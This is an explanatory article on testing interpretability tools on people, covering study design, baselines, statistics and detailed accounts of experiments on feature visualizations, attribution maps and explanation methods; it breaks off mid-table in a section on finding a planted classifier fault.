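# Testing interpretability tools on people: crowdworkers, experts and the statistics of small accuracy gains

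## What a human-subject study of an interpretability tool is

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Most of the models studied are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "lorikeet", by passing numbers through many layers of small computing elements. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are mostly right. No programmer writes the rules it follows, and a person can learn almost nothing from looking at the numbers alone. Interpretability tools are methods that show people how the model works in a form that is easier to understand, such as a picture or a sentence.

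In a human-subject study of an interpretability tool, people answer questions about a model with or without the tool, and the experimenters compare how often the answers are right in each case. The difference is often only a few percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on the study's design and statistics.

### Four kinds of tool

Some tools explain one unit of a network at a time. A unit is a single channel or neuron. For every input it produces a number, its activation, which is high when the input contains whatever the unit responds to. A feature visualization is a synthetic image made to activate one unit as strongly as possible. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method (a CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image classifier). A program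 starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. Without further constraints the result still looks noisy, so the makers add some that favor more natural-looking pictures, which is one reason sceptics doubt how faithful the pictures are. For a unit that responds to dogs, a good feature visualization might show whether an eye is enough to activate it or whether it takes the whole face.

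An attribution map is a heatmap over a single input that marks the regions an algorithm scores as important to the model's output. On a photograph that a classifier has labeled "lorikeet", the map might highlight the beak and breast. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that such maps show which parts of the input matter but not what the network does with them, and that different algorithms can produce quite different maps for the same prediction.

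Showing people similar training examples is a much simpler method. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people a photograph's three nearest training images, as measured in the network's internal representation, from the category the classifier had assigned to it. The equivalent for a single unit is a few real photographs that activate it strongly.

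A text description is a phrase, now usually written by a language model, that states what activates a neuron or a feature. A feature is a pattern across many neurons. Researchers extract features with an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss one feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B. Their program described it as references to the Dart programming language and its core library, while the existing description on the public platform Neuronpedia was coding syntax and web development. A sentence about Dart activated the feature strongly, and a sentence about HTML buttons did not activate it at all. Both descriptions sound plausible, and a reader could not tell from the wording alone which one is wrong.

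### Why researchers test tools on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. On that definition, anyone who calls a tool's output interpretable makes a claim about its readers, and a researcher who finds their own tool's output clear has tested it on only one person. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field largely evaluated interpretability on the basis of "you'll know it when you see it".

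Tests on people are still uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested human involvement, and 128 (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. The figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would miss a user study that appears only in the body of a paper. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated with users.

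Some studies that involve people ask for their opinions. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that mainly asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no. Opinions are a poor substitute for measures of performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that participants could act on raised their scores on a task, but the closing survey showed no significant difference between those explanations, empty ones and none at all. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of software agents that learn by reward, and found that participants' accuracy rose with their confidence for one type of explanation and fell with it for another. To find out whether people understand a model, researchers therefore have to give them questions with right and wrong answers.

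### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task with the tool. If the tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients. This tests the tool's purpose directly, so success is strong evidence that the tool works. But specialists are scarce and their time is expensive, so experimenters sometimes give them a shorter version of the task.

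Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task that preserves the essence of the application. Lay people can do the simpler task, which allows larger samples at lower cost. In forward simulation, one of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, the participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. This approach assumes that a tool that helps with the simplified task would also help with the full one.

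Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score instead of human subjects, for example by measuring how closely a heatmap overlaps a box that someone has drawn around the object. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most suitable once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation that the score rewards, but they also allow it for immature methods and when an experiment on people would be unethical.

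Current work often replaces the human participant with a language model. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of a feature and predicts which of two images activates it more. It does this for 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and network, far more than any study with people. But such scores may not track human understanding. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with the accuracy of people who used the maps. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants were less accurate at 70% than at 100%, but their accuracy fell no further at 55%, and there was no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%. A real improvement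 in an automatic score can therefore make no detectable difference to people who read the explanations.

The levels also overlap. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read text descriptions of neurons and judged whether each neuron would activate on a given passage. The study therefore tested specialists on a simplified task that no physician performs at work.

### The parts of a study

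*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment with all the usual parts of a human-subject study. Its ten participants were all familiar with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The items (the material the questions were about) were 45 units of an image classifier and photographs that activated them strongly or weakly. In each trial (one question answered by one participant), the participant saw reference images for one unit at the sides of the screen and two new photographs in the middle, and clicked on the new photograph they thought would also activate the unit strongly.

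The reference images varied, and each variant is a condition. Participants saw feature visualizations in one condition, real photographs that activate the unit in another, and no reference images in the third. Every participant answered 45 main trials in each condition, giving 450 answers per condition and 1,350 in all. A baseline is the accuracy against which the experimenters compare the tool's accuracy, and here the condition without reference images can provide one. The accuracy gain is the tool's accuracy minus the baseline, in percentage points. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation the same way, as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

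Each of the ten people went through all three conditions, which made the design within-participant. Some people are better at such tasks than others, but when everyone serves in every condition those differences largely cancel out of the comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. However, people improve with practice or tire, so Borowski and colleagues alternated the order of the synthetic and the natural images from one participant to the next. People also remember what they have seen, so each participant needed new photographs for the same unit in each condition.

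Nguyen and colleagues chose a between-participant design, in which each person works with only one kind of explanation. They reasoned that switching between kinds would complicate the training and make the task harder. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the same design because it lets researchers add a new tool later by recruiting a new group, without rerunning the old ones. The drawback is that each tool is tested on different people, so a tool will look better than it is if its group happens to be more able, and only larger groups protect against this.

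### Forced choice and the level of guessing

Borowski and colleagues use a two-alternative forced choice task, in which participants must pick one of two options and exactly one is right. Someone who has no idea will be right half the time on average, so raw percentages look more impressive than they are. As a rough model, suppose a participant knows the answer in some trials and guesses at random in the rest. An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and an accuracy of 60% to knowing it in only 20%.

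(Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar name "binary forced choice" for something else, a task in which people pick the better of two explanations. No answer there is right or wrong, so the result is a preference and not an accuracy.)

The accuracy a participant can get by guessing depends on the task. With four options it is 25%. With yes-or-no questions it depends on how many of the correct answers are "yes". Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether a classifier's label for an image was right, and in each of their two sets of 450 images the label was wrong for 300. A participant who rejected every label would have been right on two thirds of the set without looking at the images. In a forced choice between two images, the experimenter can prevent this by randomizing which side the right answer is on.

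### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

If participants answer 100 independent two-alternative forced-choice trials and get 60 right, another 100 such trials would probably not give exactly 60 again. The standard error measures how far the measured accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by chance alone, which is about 5 percentage points in this example.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result, here from roughly 50% to 70%. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true accuracy. The 60 right answers are compatible with participants who do fairly well, but also, barely, with participants who are only guessing. More trials narrow the interval. With 600 right answers out of 1,000, it runs from roughly 57% to 63%.

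The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed if everybody were merely guessing. For 60 out of 100, an exact calculation gives 5.7% and a common approximation gives 4.6%. By custom, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so whether this result is significant depends on the formula, which is a good reason not to take the threshold too seriously. Because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that the tool is useless, it is not the probability that the tool is useless.

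Someone who is good at the task is good at it in every trial, so answers from the same person are not independent. A hundred answers from ten people therefore carry less information than a hundred answers from a hundred people.

Papers also differ in what they report after the average. In Borowski and colleagues' figure of 82 ± 4%, the 4 is two standard errors, so the range is close to a 95% confidence interval. Nguyen and colleagues report the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differ. For attribution maps from the GradCAM algorithm, their average is 72.6% and the standard deviation is 8.1 points. With a little over thirty participants in the group, the standard error of that average is only about 1.5 points.

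### Better than what?

"The tool helps people" can mean that people who use it do better than guessing, better than they would without it, or better than they would with something simpler. Each claim needs a different comparison, and the same data can support one but not another.

| Study and tool | Guessing | Without the tool | With the tool | With a simpler tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, feature visualizations | 50% | close to 50% | 82% | 92% (real photographs) |
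| Zimmermann and colleagues, feature visualizations | 50% | 60% | 67% | 66–67% (other reference images) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GradCAM maps, everyday images | 50% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% (three training images) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GradCAM maps, dog breeds | 50% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 57.2% (three training images) |

Every tool in the table beats a coin flip, but this is the least informative comparison, because people can also rely on what they see, their general knowledge and sometimes the model's confidence score, which Nguyen and colleagues showed to everyone. In their test with everyday images, participants with GradCAM maps scored more than 22 points above a coin flip but only 0.2 points above participants who saw no map, a difference far smaller than the standard error. On dog breeds, the maps did not improve accuracy. Every group scored below the two thirds that rejecting every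 label would have earned on the full set of images, though participants did not know what share of the labels were wrong.

Comparing a tool with no tool isolates what the tool adds, but it can still overstate the value of an elaborate method. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, feature visualizations raised participants' accuracy from near chance to 82%. Real photographs, included as a baseline, raised the same people's accuracy to 92% and let them answer faster. For someone deciding whether to generate synthetic images at all, the 10 points lost against photographs matter more than the 32 points gained over guessing. The usefulness of a simpler tool also varies by task. Showing participants three training images helped most with everyday objects, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse with those images than with no explanation.

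In *Explanations that Transfer*, five medical experts used descriptions of neurons to judge which passages activated them. Their pooled judgments were right on 27 of 30 passages, half of which activated the neuron in question. Guessing would do that well about four times in a million, so the descriptions are clearly related to the neurons' behavior. But this accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many passages the same experts would have got right with a cruder description, such as a short list of keywords.

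## One study from start to finish: predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test the common claim that feature visualizations, which are synthetic images, show what causes a unit to activate. If the claim is true, it is a reason to prefer them to photographs, which contain many things at once. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so someone looking at dog photographs that strongly activate a unit cannot easily tell whether it responds to the eyes or the face. A feature visualization should show eyes without a face if eyes alone activate the unit.

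Zimmermann and colleagues turned this into a prediction about people. Someone who knows the cause of an effect should be able to predict what happens when the cause disappears. People who have studied a unit's feature visualizations should therefore be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the unit's activation, and do so better than people who have studied photographs. The task is a simpler form of counterfactual simulation because participants choose between two given changes to the image instead of thinking of one themselves.

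### One trial

The participant sees nine reference images for one unit on the left of the screen, for instance nine feature visualizations. A photograph that strongly activates the same unit appears on the right, with two copies below it. In each copy, a square covers a different part of the picture. The participant clicks on the copy they think activates the unit more and chooses one of several numbers beneath it to show how confident they are.

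In the example the researchers used to explain the task, the feature visualizations show bird-like shapes, and the photograph contains a bird, a dog and some water. A square covers the bird in one copy of the photograph and the dog in the other. The right answer is the copy in which the bird is still visible.

The researchers placed those two squares by hand, but in the main trials a program did it. Each square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the image's side length, and covered 16% of its area. The program looked for the position that reduced the activation most and the position that left it highest. The two copies therefore differ in activation as much as a square of that size allows, and the network's activations determine the right answer.

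The researchers checked for two possible problems. Covering part of a photograph might make it so unlike the images the network was trained on that the network's activations no longer mean much, so they compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after covering. The labels agreed for 97.8% of the images. Participants might also have solved the task by recognizing a category of object, without learning anything about the unit, but the reference photographs rarely had the same label as the photograph in question.

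### Conditions, units and participants

There were five conditions, and each participant took part in only one of them.

| Condition | Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | nine feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural | photographs that activate the unit strongly | 66–67% |
| Mixed | four feature visualizations together with photographs | 66–67% |
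| Blurred | the photographs from the natural condition, blurred except for one square | 66–67% |

The blurred condition nearly tells participants the answer. The sharp square in each reference photograph is the same size as the covering squares, and the program put it where it activates the unit most, so it shows participants which part of the photograph matters.

All the units came from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Nine of its layers consist of several parallel branches. The researchers randomly picked one unit from each of two branches in each of these layers, for 18 units in total. For each unit they used ten image sets, with a different photograph to cover in each. Each participant worked through one image set, with 18 main trials, one per unit. Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk completed each image set in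 each condition, giving 50 people and 900 answers per condition, or 250 people and 4,500 answers in all.

The full paper nevertheless reports 323 recruited crowdworkers (a shorter workshop version has 317). The procedure for rejecting careless work probably explains the gap. Whenever someone failed one of five quality checks, the researchers discarded their answers and posted the same assignment again, up to three times in total. This would leave 250 usable participants and 73 rejected ones, or 23% of those recruited. The workshop version's count of 7,350 analyzed trials fits this explanation. It is exactly the total if 50 crowdworkers per condition, plus the two first authors with ten image sets each, all answered 18 main trials and three easy control questions.

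### A gain over nothing, but not over photographs

The ± values in these accuracies are two standard errors. For feature visualizations, the abstract of the full paper gives 68 ± 4% instead of 67 ± 4%. The researchers compared the conditions with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the scores of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

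Feature visualizations raised accuracy by 7 points compared with no references, and by practically nothing compared with photographs. So people get some useful information from the synthetic images. But photographs worked about as well despite their misleading correlations, which counts against the reason for making synthetic images. Each result has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so either kind of image could be a few points better than the other.

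Surprisingly, participants did no better with the blurred photographs. Perhaps they had little trouble finding the important spot in the reference images. They still had to work out what the spots had in common and then find the same thing in a new photograph.

The researchers give several reasons to think the crowdworkers were trying, which matters because careless answers would make all the tools look alike. Participants took between about 4 and 9 seconds per trial, and longer when there were reference images to study. The two first authors, who understood the task, scored only a few points higher than the crowdworkers.

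The 60% accuracy without references also needs explaining, since guessing would give 50%. The photograph alone contains some clues. A unit is more likely to respond to the main object than to the background, and always choosing the copy where the main object is less covered gives the right answer 63% of the time.

### Variation between units and images

Accuracy differed greatly between units, which these averages don't show. For most of the 18 units, it was close to or just above 50%. For one unit in an early layer, it was clearly below 50%, so people were systematically misled about what that unit responds to. Accuracy was noticeably higher for a few units, including one in a late layer that seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern. That pattern is easy to spot in both the reference images and the covered photographs. For the hardest units, neither kind of image clearly shows what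 the unit responds to.

Accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the type of reference image. The workshop version mentions a few units for which visualizations raised accuracy by about 20 points. This is weak evidence that feature visualizations work very well for some units, because each unit had only 50 answers per condition. The difference between two conditions on a single unit then has a standard error of nearly 10 points, even if all answers are independent. If the true gain were 7 points for every unit, one or two of the 18 would still show a gain of 20 points or more by chance.

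Results for single image sets are even noisier. Only five people answered each question in each condition, so one person's answer changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Another source of variation is the difference in activation between the two copies. The researchers divided this difference by the activation of the uncovered photograph. The result varied widely, even though every photograph activated its unit strongly. Accuracy tended to rise with this relative difference, more clearly in one of the two branches than in the other. If both squares change the activation by almost the same amount, there is still a right answer, but even someone who understands the unit well may not be able to find it. Such trials pull accuracy in every condition toward 50% and shrink the gain that any tool can show.

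The researchers also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The averages never exceeded 0.40. People who saw unmodified photographs agreed with each other more than people who saw only feature visualizations, perhaps because photographs are more familiar. If feature visualizations isolated the cause as clearly as claimed, we would expect the people who studied them to agree more.

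### What the researchers concluded

On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues say that feature visualizations support causal understanding only about as well as alternatives such as photographs, and not much better than no visualizations. The two versions of their paper differ in tone. In the workshop version they call the method more limited than people had assumed, while in the full paper they deny that it provides any causal understanding beyond what much simpler methods provide.

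They also list limitations. The squares all had the same size and shape, so a square might cover far more than the part that matters, or only some of it. This limits how precisely the task can test understanding. The units all came from one network, and the feature visualizations all came from one method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. A better method or a different network could give a different result.

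### The MACO study

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed such a method and tested it on a version of the same task. They observed that Olah's method produces noisy, barely readable pictures for newer and deeper networks. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (how it is shifted). People recognize objects mainly by the phases. The new method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases. It can also add a transparency mask that hides the parts of the picture that mattered little during optimization.

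Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific in September 2023 and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. They randomly assigned each person to Olah's visualizations, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or a control condition with no visualizations. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 units in each of three networks: the CNNs VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network. The reference images were a grid of four feature visualizations.

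Unlike in 2021, the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for one of the network's labels, such as broccoli, peacock or cowboy boot. This affected the difficulty of the task. In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and participants in the control condition were right 83% of the time. The square that left the activation highest often landed on the background, so anyone could guess that the copy with the visible object was the right one. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore put that square on another object in the photograph or on a different part of the same object.

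The paper shows the accuracy in each condition only in a chart and gives the test results in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. An increase of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds. The tests use a mixed-effects logistic regression, which accounts for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between classes.

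| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of the odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no visualizations | 0.69 | 2.0 | below 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask, against no visualizations | 0.92 | 2.5 | below 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask, against Olah's method | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| MACO without mask, against Olah's method | 0.66 | 1.9 | below 0.0001 |
| Olah's method, against no visualizations (by subtraction) | 0.26 | 1.3 | not significant |

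If participants without visualizations were right 60% of the time, as in 2021, MACO would raise their accuracy to about 75% with the mask and 79% without it. These gains are large, and chance is unlikely to explain them, since the standard error on each comparison is only 0.13. Participants did somewhat better without the mask, but not significantly so.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while Olah's method does not, but their 2023 data are compatible with a small benefit from Olah's method. Subtracting the published differences gives Olah's method an advantage of 0.26 over no visualizations. In the 2021 study, the rise from 60% to 67% corresponds to a difference of 0.30. The two studies therefore led to opposite conclusions about the same method despite similar estimates, although the similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the units, the networks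 and the placement of the squares all differed. If the standard error is again about 0.13, the advantage of 0.26 is two standard errors, which would be barely significant on its own and not significant after the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants found ViT significantly harder to predict than either of the other two networks. The researchers also tried a statistical model in which the benefit of each visualization could vary by network. It fitted the data about as well as the model without this variation, so they kept the simpler one. The results give little reason to say that MACO helps more with one network than another.

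More importantly, the MACO study had no condition with photographs. In 2021 photographs had worked as well as feature visualizations, which cast doubt on the whole approach. A method that clearly beats Olah's may well beat photographs too, but this experiment could not show that. Output units also pose a somewhat different problem from units inside the network. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the synthetic image knows which object has to stay visible, but for a unit halfway through the network, there may be no familiar object to recognize.

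### Later uses of the task

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, includes the MACO experiment with its 174 participants. It is a reprint and so adds no independent confirmation.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did collect new answers, giving the occlusion task to 42 people as a supplement to a larger user study. The task covered four output units and nine inner units of ResNet50. Their method, also called VITAL, makes a synthetic image whose activations inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs. On the inner units, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with a method based on Olah's. On the output units, the accuracies were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%, respectively.

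Görgün and colleagues take this as confirmation that VITAL is better, but the percentages are based on few answers. They are consistent with 42 answers per method on the output units and 126 on the inner units, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers on the output units and eight on the inner units. Even if all the answers were independent, a lead of eight would give a p-value of about 0.06. Görgün and colleagues also report no condition without visualizations. In the MACO pilot, people without visualizations reached 83%, so it is unclear how much any of the methods contributed to the scores of 87% to 100%.

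Three of the researchers behind MACO have since moved away from forced choice. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) criticize the related task used by Borowski and colleagues, which shows weakly activating reference images alongside strongly activating ones. In a control experiment, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about it. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above 50%. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, and participants could use them to rule out the wrong answer. The occlusion task doesn't allow this shortcut because it has no weakly activating images, though its participants also reached 60% without any references.

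Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature appeared, or to describe the feature in words, rather than choose between two images. Every participant saw a synthetic MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps of those photographs together. This design suits the researchers' aim of finding out which of six networks has features that people can understand, but it cannot show how much people learn from the synthetic image and how much from the photographs and heatmaps.

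## Choosing what participants do

In the occlusion task, participants judge how covering part of an image changes the activation of one unit. Few users of a model need to know that. Users may want to predict the model's outputs, catch its mistakes or find out whether it has learned something it shouldn't have, and a tool that helps with one of these goals can be useless for the others. Most studies give participants one of four types of task.

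| Task | Question for the participant | What determines the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | What will the model output here? | The model's actual output |
| Judging an output | Is this output right? | The true label of the input |
| Finding a fault | What has the model wrongly learned to rely on? | A fault that the researchers planted |
| Rating a description | Does this input fit the description? | Nothing, because the ratings are the measurement |

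### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. One classifier sorted sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative, and the other used facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's behavior around one input and lists five words or facts with their weights. Anchor searches for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier nearly always gives the same output. The prototype method shows a known example that the classifier treats as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. A composite explanation combines the other four.

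Simple forward simulation, with the explanation shown next to the input, doesn't work well here because the explanation can reveal the answer, a problem called answer leakage. A LIME explanation includes the probability that the classifier assigns to its output, so participants can read off the answer without understanding anything. Other explanations reveal it less directly. For example, a list of heavily weighted positive words next to a review is a strong hint that the classifier called it positive. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs they explained.

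They prevented this leak in two ways. In their forward test, the explanations and the questions concern different inputs. Participants study 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predict its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the outputs for the new inputs again. The accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy between the two rounds. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true label and the classifier's output, and predict the output for an edited version of the input. In the second round they also see an explanation of the original output. The explanation may reveal that output, but participants already know it.

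Participants can also predict a classifier's output by guessing the true label. The review classifier is right about 81% of the time, so someone who correctly names the sentiment of every review would predict its output about 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the rest, which reduces the accuracy of this strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, an edit had a 50% chance of changing the output.

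The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers tested them in person, excluded three and tested ten a second time with different data and a different explanation, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. Before they saw explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The table shows the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Each answer counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

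| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

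Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one of the 20 results to reach significance by chance, so the results are modest evidence even for LIME and the prototype method. They are also weak evidence against the other methods, because with intervals this wide, an explanation that truly adds 5 points would usually look no different from a useless one.

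Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, but no group went through both rounds without explanations. Participants in the forward test also got a second look at the examples, and everyone had practiced on the same questions. If practice helps, the gains from explanations are smaller than those in the table.

Predicting a model can be hard even with an explanation, because the explanation may name something sufficient for an output when participants need to know what was necessary for it. In one example, the classifier called this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor explained the output with a single word, "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the classifier called it negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet",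 so it gave participants no information about the edited version. After seeing explanations of various kinds, 7 of 13 participants predicted the new output correctly, about as many as would by guessing.

Participants who do well on this type of task can predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test, but they may not know whether those outputs are right. Poor performance is harder to interpret because the forward test also depends on memory. Participants could not look back at the examples while answering, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

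### Judging whether an output is right

People who work with a fallible model need to know when to overrule it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by showing participants one label at a time and asking whether it was right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of task with one where participants choose among several predictions, and the two tasks give quite different impressions of the same tools.

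The researchers tested four tools. GradCAM makes attribution maps for an existing classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmaps show the evidence it uses. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that compare parts of the image with small patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. Most of the images showed birds from 200 species, which few participants could have identified on their own. They also hid the names of the predicted classes.

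In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. There were 19 studies, each with 50 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Tool and images | Believed a right prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right one of four when the model was right | Picked the right one of four when the model was wrong |
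|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| GradCAM, everyday images | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, everyday images | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With GradCAM on birds, participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps hardly helped them tell the two apart. If the researchers had tested only right predictions, the maps would have looked like a success. Kim and colleagues call the belief in wrong predictions confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused this trust. People may simply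 tend to believe a computer's answer.

The distinction task makes this tendency harmless, since someone who finds all four predictions convincing still has to choose one, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. GradCAM did very well on birds when the model was right, with participants choosing correctly 71.2% of the time. When the model was wrong, they did about as well as if they had guessed.

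Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted, and the answers help to explain the drop. With GradCAM on birds, participants identified the predicted class 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. It seems they could often see which class the model favored, which is also the correct class when the model is right. To catch a mistake, they would have to see that the favored class was wrong. The maps gave them almost no help with that, and a study that tested only correct predictions would have missed this problem.

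Hiding the class names stops participants from relying on what they know about birds. But without names or explanations they could only guess, so Kim and colleagues compared participants' results only with chance. This comparison can show whether an explanation contains any usable information, but not whether it helps someone who can also read the label, as most real users can.

The researchers also had to simplify some explanations. The ProtoTree model has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the distinction task made only the last two decisions themselves. Even a good score would have applied only to this reduced version.

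At the end of each study, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average they asked for 6.2 extra percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones, even though the explanations barely helped them notice errors.

### Finding a planted fault

Developers often hope that interpretability tools will reveal faults they don't know about. This is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore build a model with a known fault and check whether participants can find it.

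In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. In the training images, Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the shape of the blocks also varied with leg position. The classifier learned to use color and shape as well as legs. Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Legs, color and shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

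In the simplest condition, participants saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the classifier's output favored one animal or the other. A second group saw counterfactual images, in which one picture gradually changes so that the classifier's output moves from one animal to the other. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, which are groups of images with highlighted regions that the network represents similarly. Of 240 people recruited on Prolific, 192 remained after the researchers removed those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings.

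| Condition | Participants | All attributes | Legs | Color | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

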